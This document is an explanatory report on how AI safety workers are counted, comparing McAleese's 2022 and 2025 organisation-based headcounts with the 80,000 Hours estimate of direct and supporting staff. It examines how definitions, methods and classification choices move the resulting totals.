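# Counting governance, policy, advocacy, field-building and operations roles in the AI safety workforce

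## Who works on AI safety and how they are counted

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People who try to count its workforce usually use a narrower definition. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. This definition excludes problems such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. The workforce includes machine-learning researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits, as well as people who draft policy, lobby legislators, run training programmes, award grants and keep accounts. Estimates of its size range from about 50 to a few thousand, partly because the field has grown since the lowest estimate was made several years ago, and partly because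 people disagree about whom to count.

### One nonprofit, three totals

A hypothetical AI safety nonprofit has 20 full-time staff. Fourteen are technical researchers, who run experiments on AI models or work on the theory of how to make them safe. A policy analyst writes papers on how governments could require testing before a model's release, and a lobbyist takes those papers to legislators. A communications officer explains the group's concerns to journalists and the public. A fellowship manager runs a summer programme that pairs newcomers with the senior researchers. A finance officer pays the salaries and files the accounts, and a director raises money and sets priorities.

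| Staff | Technical researchers only | All direct workers | All staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 technical researchers | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Policy analyst | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lobbyist | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Communications officer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fellowship manager | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finance officer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Director | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **17** | **20** |

Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as safety research, governance research or advocacy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the term "complementary roles" for the staff who support it, such as operations staff and managers. Hilton (2023) estimated the two groups separately for the charity in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, but acknowledged uncertainty about which roles count as direct work.

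In the imagined nonprofit, for example, the direct total drops to 16 if the communications officer mostly maintains the website, because that job is then support. The total rises to 19 instead if the counter considers training new researchers and setting the research agenda to be work on the problem, and so adds the fellowship manager and the director. The totals at either end of the table are much easier to determine, because they require only a job title or a payroll.

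### What the roles and units mean

Technical AI safety work is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual research meant to make AI systems safe. Non-technical work is all other work done to reduce AI risk, but studies differ on how much of it they count. In 2022 McAleese's second category was non-technical research, which covered governance, policy and "meta-level" work such as the headcount itself. Read strictly, that category includes only one worker at the nonprofit, the policy analyst, but this reading is uncertain because McAleese also used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety. McAleese's follow-up, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), covers non-technical work "like governance and advocacy", so it also includes the lobbyist. Someone who takes "non-technical" to mean all staff outside technical research would count six non-technical workers at the nonprofit.

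Governance work means researching, designing or administering rules and institutions for AI. Policy analysts do it, as do officials at regulators and employees who write an AI company's internal rules on when it may release a model. Advocacy means trying to change what governments, companies or the public do, and includes lobbying, campaigning and public communication. A policy analyst who drafts a bill and then presents it to legislators does both, so anyone compiling a table with one row per person has to choose a category for that analyst.

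Field-building is recruiting, training, connecting and housing the people who work on AI safety. Some writers also include grantmaking and communication. Operations covers the finance, legal work, hiring, events, and office and programme management needed to run an organisation. The fellowship manager fits both definitions. In the hiring debate of 2026, writers often used "generalist" for people in operations, field-building, programme management or leadership. By that usage, the nonprofit has three generalists: the fellowship manager, the finance officer and the director.

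Trainees are harder to classify. Suppose the summer programme brings in ten fellows. Hilton left out people who are still building skills for a future safety job. McAleese included participants in research training programmes, along with master's and doctoral students working on AI safety, in a catch-all row of about 80 technical researchers. Depending on whose rule applies, the fellows add between zero and ten people to the technical total, compared with the nonprofit's six non-research staff.

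The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which is one person's full-time work. If two of the nonprofit's fourteen researchers went half-time, it would still employ 20 people but would have 19 FTE, 13 of them technical. Hilton applied the unit more strictly, counting only time spent on existential risks from AI, so a full-time company researcher who divides the week equally between safety and making the product faster is half an FTE. Such a figure depends on a judgement about subject matter as well as on working hours, and outsiders rarely have timesheets to check it against.

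### A person's job and an employer's business

Labour statisticians have long separated two questions that AI safety headcounts tend to run together. Under the definitions in BLS's *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a worker's occupation is the type of work that person does, and the worker's industry is the business activity of the employer. By occupation, the nonprofit's finance officer belongs with the accountants at banks and bakeries. By industry, the same person works in AI safety. An alignment researcher at a large software company is the opposite case, a safety worker by occupation and a software-industry worker by industry. (Alignment research tries to give AI systems goals that accord with human ones.)

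Counting staff by their employer's stated purpose can give a much higher figure than counting them by job, even at an employer that describes itself as working on safety. Anthropic, an AI developer, called itself an "AI safety and research company" in 2021. In *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the industry, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) put the share of Anthropic's staff on long-term alignment research at 42%, the highest of any organisation they looked at. Counting all of Anthropic's staff on the basis of its stated purpose would have more than doubled that figure.

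Most AI safety headcounts are organisation-based, so they combine judgements about employers and jobs. The counter first lists organisations that do relevant work, then estimates how many people at each one do that work. The second step is clear in McAleese's lists, where OpenAI and DeepMind appear among both the technical and the non-technical organisations, with 20 people in one list and 10 in the other. This step is easier to skip for smaller groups. A commenter asking how many researchers the Future of Life Institute had pointed out that the nonprofit does more policy and field-building than research and named only about two researchers on its team page. McAleese, who was counting people with relevant jobs, found five there in AI policy and governance and settled on an estimate of four.

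An organisation-based count also misses anyone whose employer is not on the list, such as a civil servant who works full-time on AI rules or a professor working alone on AI safety.

Official research statistics also count only some support staff. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for measuring research and development, covers researchers, technicians and those supporting staff who contribute directly to research projects. It includes an accountant who manages the budget of a single research team but excludes a general accounts department. The nonprofit's finance officer, who serves all 20 people, would therefore fall outside the total, although an all-staff count of the AI safety field would include that job.

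### Why anyone counts

The most common reason for counting AI safety workers is to judge how neglected the problem is. McAleese assumes that the value of additional work in an area is proportional to its neglect, so one more researcher matters more in a field of a hundred than in a field of a hundred thousand. A rough number is enough for this purpose if it is low. Hilton spent about two days on the 80,000 Hours estimate and doubted that more effort would change it enough to affect anyone's decision. The charity still argues from neglect, but with a larger number. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change.

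A headcount does not show how many people would be enough. A reader of Hilton's estimate asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted its figure to rise to 500 or to 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTE looked like a minimally sufficient number, based on what similar problems had required. No definition could have brought the field near that number when it had perhaps a hundred people, but with a total in the low thousands, counting support staff could determine whether the field has reached it.

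Counts are also used to measure growth, which a change of definition can distort. If one survey counted 14 people at the imagined nonprofit and the next, using a wider definition, counted 20, the organisation would seem to have grown by 43% without hiring anybody. When BLS introduced a new list of occupations in January 2011, the scope of many occupations changed, sometimes under the same title, and BLS warned that the new figures were not strictly comparable with the old ones. For an earlier change, it coded three years of survey records under both systems and published conversion factors. Someone comparing a technical-only count of AI safety workers with a later, wider one has no such conversion factors. Even a revision under the same definition can look like growth. 80,000 Hours raised its figure from 300 to 400 in December 2022, but Hilton attributed the increase to better estimation,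 with no notable change in the number of researchers.

The remaining use of a workforce count is to find out which workers are scarce. A talent bottleneck is a kind of worker whose scarcity limits what the whole field can do, even when money and ideas are available. A technical-only count cannot reveal a bottleneck in finance or programme management because it leaves out those staff. A wide count includes them, but on its own it cannot show whether there are too few. At the nonprofit, it would record one finance officer and fourteen researchers, but one finance officer may be all that 20 people need. Judging whether a role is scarce requires information about unfilled posts and the quality of applicants, or about work that stalled because nobody was available to do it.

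### The early technical-only figures

The early estimates that still circulate covered only technical researchers. McAleese lists three: about 50 people in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021 and about 100 in 2022. Their origins are less orderly than the sequence they form.

McAleese credits the figure of 50 full-time technical workers worldwide to an article in the news outlet Vox. The article is probably the introduction to AI risk that EA Handbook (2020) linked to in November 2020, in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. (The handbook is a reading list from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.) The Vox article's URL contains the date 21 December 2018, so unless Vox updated the number later, the figure dates from about two years earlier than McAleese says.

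Fifty was also near the low end of the counts possible around that time, which came from strict definitions. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* compares several overlapping lists. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work, and the author knew of 37 of them who worked full-time. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. A Google group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior, and the AI Watch database listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

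The 2021 figure comes from a slide by Hogarth and Benaich, who reported fewer than 100 alignment researchers across seven leading industry and academic labs. A note on the slide excludes safety work on nearer-term problems. The figure also doesn't cover independent researchers or smaller groups, so it is not a world total. The summary of the same report gives fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs. McAleese lists the figure of fewer than 100 as the number of people working full-time on technical alignment, without mentioning the seven organisations.

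A year later, State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimated that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, compared with under 100 in the previous edition. The comparison is doubtful because the older figure included academic labs and covered only long-term alignment. McAleese's table for the same year lists only 55 technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two sources may have counted different labs, but a gap of that size suggests that they also defined "safety researcher" differently.

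Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the figure of about 100 researchers for 2022 in a Twitter thread arguing that the field was not saturated. Todd estimated that there were about ten groups with about ten researchers each, up from some 30 researchers in 2017. Other forum posts that year gave 150, or a range of 100 to 200. In October 2022, Todd commented under McAleese's post that the thread had been off-the-cuff and had missed the latest year of growth. Todd's newer estimate was 300 technical researchers, which Todd considered more likely to be too high than too low.

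The sequence combines a worldwide figure of uncertain date, a tally of seven organisations, and a guess that its author soon tripled. It supports the claim that very few people did technical safety research in those years, but it can't reliably show a growth rate. Later counts are far higher, starting with McAleese's own 2022 count of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers.

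## Two counts by organisation, 2022 and 2025

McAleese produced two of the main headcounts of AI safety workers, three years apart. In September 2022, McAleese arrived at 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers and rounded the figures up to 300 and 100. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, puts the field at about 600 FTE of technical work and 500 FTE of non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. The technical figure doubled and the non-technical figure rose fivefold, but McAleese had also changed who was included in the non-technical group.

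### From team pages to totals

Both studies count people by organisation. For the 2022 estimates, McAleese relied most on web pages naming an organisation's researchers, then on asking someone who worked there, then on counting the people who wrote its safety publications, and least on LinkedIn's figures for its staff. Each row of the 2022 tables has a lower bound, an upper bound and McAleese's confidence rating for the estimate.

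Counting staff required judgement even when an organisation had a detailed team page. The website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, named eight researchers, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. The table lists 25 people rather than 40, partly because McAleese doubted that all of them worked there full-time and partly because some were probably already counted in another row.

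McAleese used a different method to count people outside the listed organisations. For technical research, McAleese started with authors who posted on the Alignment Forum, but a reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that most of them worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese then individually checked the authors who had posted over a six-month period and found about 80 who worked at none of the listed organisations. For non-technical research, McAleese started with the about 45 people who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance". Roughly eight of them worked outside the listed organisations, and McAleese entered ten.

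The range for non-technical researchers, 41 to 203, is the sum of the thirteen lower bounds and the sum of the thirteen upper bounds. If the errors in the rows were independent, some would cancel out, and the range should be narrower. But errors of definition are not independent, because anyone with a looser definition of who counts would raise the count in nearly every row. The widest row is for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, where McAleese estimated ten relevant researchers, with an upper bound of 40. McAleese estimated a total of 400 but, in the post's conclusion, offered 100 as a conservative order-of-magnitude figure.

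For the 2025 study, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, also shared data. McAleese then made an intuitive guess at each organisation's FTE based on its website's team page, LinkedIn and published work. The 2025 tables have no bounds or confidence ratings, so readers can't tell which figures came from complete staff lists and which were mostly guesses.

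The 2025 tables also have no catch-all row for people outside the listed organisations. In 2022, the technical catch-all row held 80 people, 29% of the technical total. In 2025, a researcher outside the listed organisations appears only if McAleese gave that person a separate row, as with Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, who each count as an organisation of one. The 2025 study therefore dropped a category from the technical count while widening the non-technical count.

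The 2025 totals differ slightly between versions of the post. An early version on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives 489 FTE at 45 non-technical organisations and 620 FTE at active technical organisations. The version on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives 500 FTE at 49 non-technical organisations and 604 FTE at active technical ones. McAleese later changed the text of the EA Forum post to match the LessWrong figures, but its non-technical table still lists 45 organisations and 489 FTE, so a breakdown by type of work has to start from the 489.

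### The argument over non-technical researchers in 2022

McAleese's first table, published in 2022, listed 93 non-technical researchers. A commenter called Mauricio thought this was far too many and went through the table row by row. Mauricio argued that only a few CSET researchers belonged in the count, because CSET did not focus on AI safety. Mauricio also estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, both at Cambridge, had at most a few relevant people between them, not 15, and that Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had about three, not ten.

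Mauricio also knew of no full-time non-technical research staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which gives university research groups administrative help, or at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The table listed 15 between them. Removing these and making a few smaller cuts brought the total down to about 42. Mauricio then added eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities and perhaps five at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, both missing from the table, for a final total of about 55.

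McAleese replied that Mauricio's estimate seemed more accurate, then re-estimated many of the rows. McAleese removed BERI and SERI because they did not seem to have any full-time researchers, and moved GoodAI, an AI company with ten people in the table, to the technical side. McAleese also lowered the figures for Epoch, the two Cambridge centres and the Future of Life Institute. Based on the numbers in the comments, these changes lowered the count by 40 people.

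Other changes added 33. McAleese raised OpenAI and DeepMind from five to ten each, after another reader said that OpenAI had more than five non-technical people. McAleese also added Rethink Priorities with eight, Open Philanthropy with five and the catch-all row with ten. The new total was 86, seven below the first, although McAleese had changed or removed most of the original rows.

Most of the remaining gap between 86 and 55 comes from the two companies, the catch-all row and CSET. Mauricio thought the catch-all row should be about four. At CSET, McAleese saw a core group of about five and another 20 to 30 people. The centre had published more than 20 papers that year, about half of them on AI governance, so McAleese kept the estimate of ten. Mauricio had heard that the number of people focused on safety was well under ten. With 13 rows, a few disagreements of this size can move the total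 by more than a third.

The removal of BERI and SERI shows how the 2022 rule treated support work. The rule counted only researchers, so it excluded BERI's staff, whose role is to help researchers. McAleese applied it less strictly elsewhere. AI Impacts, a small group that studies the long-term effects of AI, had two researchers and two support staff when McAleese checked its website, but McAleese left its estimate at three. McAleese also counted five people at Open Philanthropy as non-technical researchers, although the organisation mainly gives out money.

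### What the 2025 table includes

McAleese's 2025 count dropped the requirement to do research and included advocacy. The table lists 20 FTE at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and 10 at ControlAI, another campaign group. A strict reading of the 2022 definition would have excluded almost all of these people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, appears in both tables because it turned from technical research to advocacy, and McAleese recorded the change as one organisation closing and another starting. The technical table gives it ten FTE and 2024 as its year of closure. The non-technical table gives it five FTE and lists it as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024.

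McAleese gave every non-technical organisation a single label and plotted the labels on graphs. The totals below are sums of the table's rows.

| Label | Organisations | FTE | Share of FTE | Largest entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% | European AI Office (50), Centre for the Governance of AI (40), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20), AI Objectives Institute (16) |
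| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% | Epoch AI |
| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 | 1% | The AI Whistleblower Initiative |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 | Under 1% | AI Lab Watch |
| **Total** | **45** | **489** | **100%** | |

Excluding advocacy, whistleblower support and the watchdog leaves 404 FTE. The 2022 rule would have produced a different figure, because the governance label covers officials as well as researchers. The largest entry in the table is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Its staff may mostly check whether companies comply with the law, which is governance work but not research.

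The advocacy total of 79 FTE covers staff at organisations that mainly do advocacy, whatever their own roles. A policy researcher at Pause AI would be in that total, while a lobbyist at a research institute would be in the research total. The number of people who do advocacy could therefore be higher or lower.

Operations staff are even harder to identify. McAleese estimated what fraction of each non-technical organisation's FTE focused on AI safety, a test based on subject matter. An accountant at an institute that works only on AI governance could count fully under that test, or not at all if McAleese had only researchers and policy staff in mind. McAleese doesn't specify which in the post, so the 489 could include anywhere from no operations staff to a substantial minority.

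### Field-builders and grantmakers

Neither 2025 table has a label for field-building, grantmaking or operations. The 15 FTE at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work, are listed under research.

The technical table includes some field-builders. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has 20 FTE. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, has 18. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which runs a similar one in London, has 10, including its related programmes. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other disciplines, has 5. These four organisations account for 53 FTE.

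Moving all 53 to the non-technical side would lower the active technical total from 604 to 551 and raise the non-technical total from 489 to 542, or from 500 to 553 on the revised figure. The technical share of the field would drop from about 55% to about half. Whether the 2025 count shows that most AI safety workers are technical therefore depends on how four organisations are classified.

However, fifty-three is probably too many to move, because some of the people at these organisations do technical research. McAleese also used published work as a guide to staff numbers, so part of the figure for a training programme may count researchers who passed through it rather than the people who ran it.

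The examples in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* can be used to check McAleese's tables for other field-builders. The charity is among those that count grantmaking and public communication as field-building. Several of its examples are in the tables under other labels. McAleese lists Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, a university group, with five technical FTE under the safety of large language models, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, with five FTE under advocacy.

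Many of the organisations that 80,000 Hours names are in neither table:

- BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and Kairos supports university groups.
- SPAR offers research mentoring, and Tarbell trains journalists who cover AI.
- Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) run policy fellowships.
- The Future Impact Group runs fellowships for people starting careers in AI safety.
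- Longview Philanthropy makes grants.
- 80,000 Hours itself gives career advice.

Some of the omitted organisations are large compared with those in the table. BlueDot Impact's *About us* puts its team in 2026 at 20 people, as many as McAleese counted at Pause AI, with plans to reach 50 within a year. Not all of them would count in full, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. 80,000 Hours also put the team at only seven earlier in 2026. The omission of IAPS is odd because it does policy research as well as running a fellowship, so it would have qualified even under the narrower 2022 rule.

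Research and training are difficult to separate at organisations that do both. McAleese lists the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) with 40 FTE under governance. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI counted a record 74 people on its full-time, three-month fellowship. Together they worked about 18.5 full-time years, nearly half of the 40 FTE. McAleese doesn't say whether the 40 include fellows or the staff who select and look after them.

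### Objections from inside the field

The most specific complaint about overcounting came from an employee of the Leverhulme Centre, for which McAleese gives 25 FTE. The centre studies a wide range of questions in AI governance, ethics and the humanities. The employee guessed that only about a quarter of this work concerned the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. A quarter of 25 is about six, close to the four that McAleese settled on in 2022. If the employee is right, most of the centre's apparent growth between the two counts came from including staff who work on other topics.

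The same employee expected similar trouble with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body with 15 FTE in the table. Keeping only a quarter of that entry and the Leverhulme Centre's would cut their combined total from 40 FTE to 10. McAleese accepted that the fractions were guesses, sometimes too high, and offered to lower the Leverhulme Centre's figure, but the table under the post still lists 25 FTE.

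The employee also asked why McAleese included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But OpenAI is in both tables, with 15 technical and ten governance FTE. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical FTE and no non-technical FTE, although it employs policy staff, and xAI is in neither table. McAleese promised to add more of the leading companies to the non-technical list, which may explain some of the four extra organisations in the revised total.

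A researcher from CHAI thought that undercounting was the bigger problem, because the study measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and many people who work on AI safety are employed elsewhere. The researcher could vouch for this in academia and expected it to be true in other sectors. McAleese agreed and described the count as a proxy for the size of the field. McAleese gave the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on benchmarks and developing new alignment methods, and who would not be counted. The CHAI researcher was also thinking of people who work on safety more or less full-time but don't describe themselves that way. Adding up fractions of a working week would still miss them, because the person counting would first have to know they exist.

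McAleese considered adding an "other" category to deal with this. The 2022 study had one, and it was the largest row in the technical table.

The list of organisations is also incomplete. The CHAI researcher noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and asked whether university centres for "responsible AI" should count. Another reader was surprised not to find the policy groups Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations, which McAleese had never come across while searching. The figures for listed groups could also be quite inaccurate. McAleese put CHAI at ten FTE, while the CHAI researcher estimated 18.

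McAleese also made one plain error in the other direction. The first version of the technical table had two rows for Apart Research, which organises research sprints and hackathons on AI safety, with ten and 40 FTE. When a reader asked whether the second row stood for volunteers, McAleese answered that it was a mistake. The corrected table has a single row of 30 FTE. Its rows add up to 629 FTE, of which 604 are at active organisations, but the total at the foot of the table is still the old figure of 645.

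A more general argument for an undercount is that McAleese's figure for technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 study to more than 100 in the 2025 study. One reader suggested that each new count finds people who had already been working in the field for years. If so, the current count is probably missing people too. The reader estimated that the field is 50 to 100% larger than the count, which would mean roughly 1,650 to 2,200 people.

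McAleese's reply supports only part of this. The later study includes more organisations, as the reader's theory predicts, but McAleese had also simplified the model of the past. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily to its present size, while the 2025 version assumed that it had always been that size, and so gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Much of the upward revision for early years therefore comes from the model and is not evidence that people are missing from the count today.

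### A test using BlueDot's former students

Figures on BlueDot's alumni also suggest that 1,100 is too low. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. In the same article, 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at over a thousand people in 2025, citing McAleese. If both numbers were right and used the same definition, about nine in ten AI safety workers would have taken a BlueDot course.

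That is very hard to believe. BlueDot started in 2021, and by McAleese's count about 400 people already worked in the field in 2022. Even if none of them left, and all of the roughly 700 people who joined by 2025 had taken a course, 300 of the original 400 would also have to be former students. Some early workers did take the courses, but most established researchers had little reason to take an introductory course in their own subject.

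Timing explains only a little of the mismatch. The 80,000 Hours article dates from 2026 and McAleese's count from September 2025. If the field had grown by a quarter in the meantime, in line with McAleese's estimates of annual growth, it would have had about 1,375 people, and former BlueDot students would still make up more than 70% of them.

More likely, the two figures cover different people. BlueDot says it traced one earlier group, the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course. Staff checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed former students in January 2024. They concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time, compared with 18 when the course began. Those 123 people would make up 11% of the field as McAleese measured it in 2025.

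Tracing individuals picks up people whom a list of organisations misses, including staff at the training and fellowship organisations absent from McAleese's tables. But "work motivated by AI safety" is a loose standard, and BlueDot has an interest in a high number because its former students' careers are its main evidence of success. The figure of nearly 1,000 may well be too high, though it would have to be several times too high to fit comfortably within a field of 1,100.

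The total implied by the BlueDot calculation depends on what share of AI safety workers have taken a BlueDot course, which nobody has measured. If half have, the total is about 2,000, and if a third have, it is about 3,000. Both numbers are in the range that people in the field now usually quote. BlueDot Impact's website refers to "a few thousand people" working to make AI go well. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about hiring people in mid-career, gives "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand", with McAleese's total as the bottom of the range. These are round numbers that aren't based on a published count, so they are consistent with the BlueDot calculation but don't confirm it.

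We can't tell much from the test about how the missing people divide between technical and non-technical work. BlueDot teaches AI governance as well as technical safety, and 80,000 Hours doesn't break down the nearly 1,000 by role. The technical majority in McAleese's count would grow if the missing people were mostly academics and company engineers, but it could disappear if they were mostly officials, policy staff and field-builders, since moving only 53 FTE from technical to non-technical work would make the two sides equal.

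## The 80,000 Hours estimate of direct and supporting staff

Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, published in January 2023, includes a separate figure for people who support researchers and advocates, which McAleese's tables do not. Hilton estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and that about 800 worked in complementary roles. Roughly three quarters of the direct workers did technical research, and the rest did advocacy or research on strategy and governance. The estimate for complementary roles is far less certain than the one for direct work.

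### Who counts as a direct worker

Hilton included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance. Engineers counted if they built systems meant mainly for safety research, but not if they built systems that safety researchers might also use.

Hilton also excluded indirect work. This includes much of AI ethics, which deals with other harms but could make a catastrophe a little less likely. It also includes work on other issues that affect AI risk, such as reducing conflict between great powers, improving institutional decision-making, and building the effective altruism movement. Someone who runs a general effective altruism group therefore doesn't count as a direct worker, even if half its members go on to AI safety jobs.

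The rules are less clear about someone who runs a course only on AI safety. That person does no research or advocacy, but isn't working on a different problem either. "Complementary" seems the best label, although Hilton's method for counting complementary staff would miss many such people.

Advocates count as direct workers in Hilton's summary, but the calculation has separate estimates only for technical safety and "governance and strategy". One of its three inputs was McAleese's 2022 count, which was meant to cover non-technical researchers only. The roughly 100 non-technical direct workers in the final figure therefore probably include too few advocates, and there is no way to tell how many.

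### Combining three estimates

Hilton estimated the number of direct workers in three ways. One used AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice started in 2017. Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers the database listed for each organisation, then judged how many full-time equivalents (FTE) worked directly on existential risk.

Another adapted a method from Gavin Leech that counts a fraction of academic computer science as relevant to AI safety. Hilton changed the fractions to fit the stricter definition and added a similar estimate for academics in other subjects. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* supports including such people, arguing that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the effective altruists who work on the problem deliberately. Its author was confident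 that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers.

The remaining estimate was McAleese's, after Hilton had recategorised a few organisations.

| Source | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) | Sum | Technical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 | 56% |
| Leech's method | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 | 85% |
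| McAleese's count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 | 77% |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** | **419** | **74%** |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, 196 × 580 × 267 is about 30.4 million, and its cube root is 312. For governance and strategy, 151 × 100 × 81 is about 1.22 million, and its cube root is 107. The two means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400.

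Hilton didn't explain the choice of a geometric mean, but it fits the assumption behind the confidence intervals that the estimates were roughly lognormal. Under that assumption, an estimate is as likely to be twice the true number as half of it, so it makes sense to average the logarithms, as a geometric mean does. It also gives less weight to a single high figure. Ordinary averages would have been higher, at 348 technical and 111 non-technical workers, or about 458 in all, mostly because of the 580 from Leech's method.

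Without Leech's method, the geometric means of the other two estimates add up to about 340. Whether the field had closer to 300 or 400 direct workers therefore depended largely on how much academic work was counted.

The published interval of 200 to 1,000 looks reasonable given the inputs. The three estimates aren't independent, because AI Watch and McAleese covered many of the same organisations and Hilton applied the same definition of direct work to all three. Taking the geometric means of their lower and upper bounds, which treats the errors as moving together, gives about 150 to 1,080. Treating the errors as independent would give a much narrower range, roughly 260 to 700.

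The technical share is less certain than "three quarters" suggests. The totals based on AI Watch and McAleese's count are almost identical, at 347 and 348, but the technical share is 56% using AI Watch and 77% using McAleese's count. AI Watch's inclusion rules may explain part of the gap. When an organisation works on several global catastrophic risks, AI Watch tries to list only the people who work on AI, but if it can't identify them, it lists everyone. Many of these organisations do policy and strategy research, so this could have raised the governance figure, although Hilton tried to correct for irrelevant staff.

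### Estimating support staff from a ratio

Hilton had no list of operations staff to count, so Hilton compared the number of researchers in 2022 with the total number of staff at each relevant organisation for which AI Watch had enough data on researchers. Hilton then applied the average of these ratios to the estimate of direct workers. This gave a mean of 770 FTE support staff, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

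A mean of 770 implies about 1.8 support workers for every direct worker. The imaginary nonprofit with 20 staff has 17 direct workers and three support workers. At Hilton's average, it would have 31 support workers. Small organisations can have a high proportion of support staff, but a field-wide average this high suggests that the ratio reflected something other than support staff.

One likely cause is that the ratio compares non-researchers with researchers but is applied to an estimate of direct workers, some of whom aren't researchers. At the nonprofit, 15 of the 20 staff are researchers (the fourteen technical ones and the policy analyst), or three for every non-researcher. Applying that ratio to the 17 direct workers gives 5.7 support staff, almost twice the real number of three. This counts the lobbyist and the communications officer twice, once as direct workers and again as non-researchers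 in the ratio.

Averaging the ratios also gives a tiny group as much weight as a large institute. Suppose one institute has 50 researchers and ten other staff, and a new group has two researchers and six other staff. Their ratios of other staff to researchers are 0.2 and 3, which average 1.6. Multiplying 1.6 by the 52 researchers gives an estimate of 83 other staff, but the two organisations have only 16.

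The entries for AI companies could distort the ratio further. AI Watch tries to list only the safety staff at a company building general-purpose AI, but where it can't identify them, it again lists everyone. A product manager or salesperson at such a company would then appear to be support staff for the safety researchers.

The implausibly low bound of 2 probably comes from Hilton's assumption that the ratio of support workers to direct workers was normally distributed, which allows values below zero. With an average of 1.8 support workers per direct worker, a standard deviation of about 1.1 would be enough to put the bottom 5% at or below zero. The lower end of the interval for support staff would then be close to zero, although a few team pages would show that the field employed more than two. At the upper end, a high ratio combined with a high estimate of direct workers pushes the figure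 above 2,000.

### What AI Watch can and cannot see

AI Watch includes people who do general work, such as office management, only if they work at an AI safety organisation. It therefore counts them by their employer's business, as an industry count would. This makes it unusually useful for estimating the number of finance officers, recruiters, event organisers and managers at research organisations.

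AI Watch has left out funders, so grantmakers don't contribute to the ratio. Rice hoped that a separate website tracking donations would cover them. Other gaps come from the way contributors collect the data. They are instructed to look at archived team pages, LinkedIn, blogs and Facebook, but most organisations don't put interns on their team pages, and start and end dates for jobs are hard to find. Someone who left in 2021 may still look like a current employee in 2022 if nobody has entered an end date. The database has checks for this, such as a search for people with two apparently current jobs at one organisation, but they won't catch someone who left the organisation altogether. Another check looks for people with the same surname at one organisation, in case "Alex" and "Alexander" are the same person.

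The ratio's largest omission is organisations that employ no researchers. A charity that only runs introductory courses, a shared office or a careers service can't supply a ratio of staff to researchers, and if it has no direct workers, it adds nothing to the number that Hilton multiplied. Hilton's 770 is best read as an estimate of support staff inside organisations that do direct work. It leaves out most independent field-builders.

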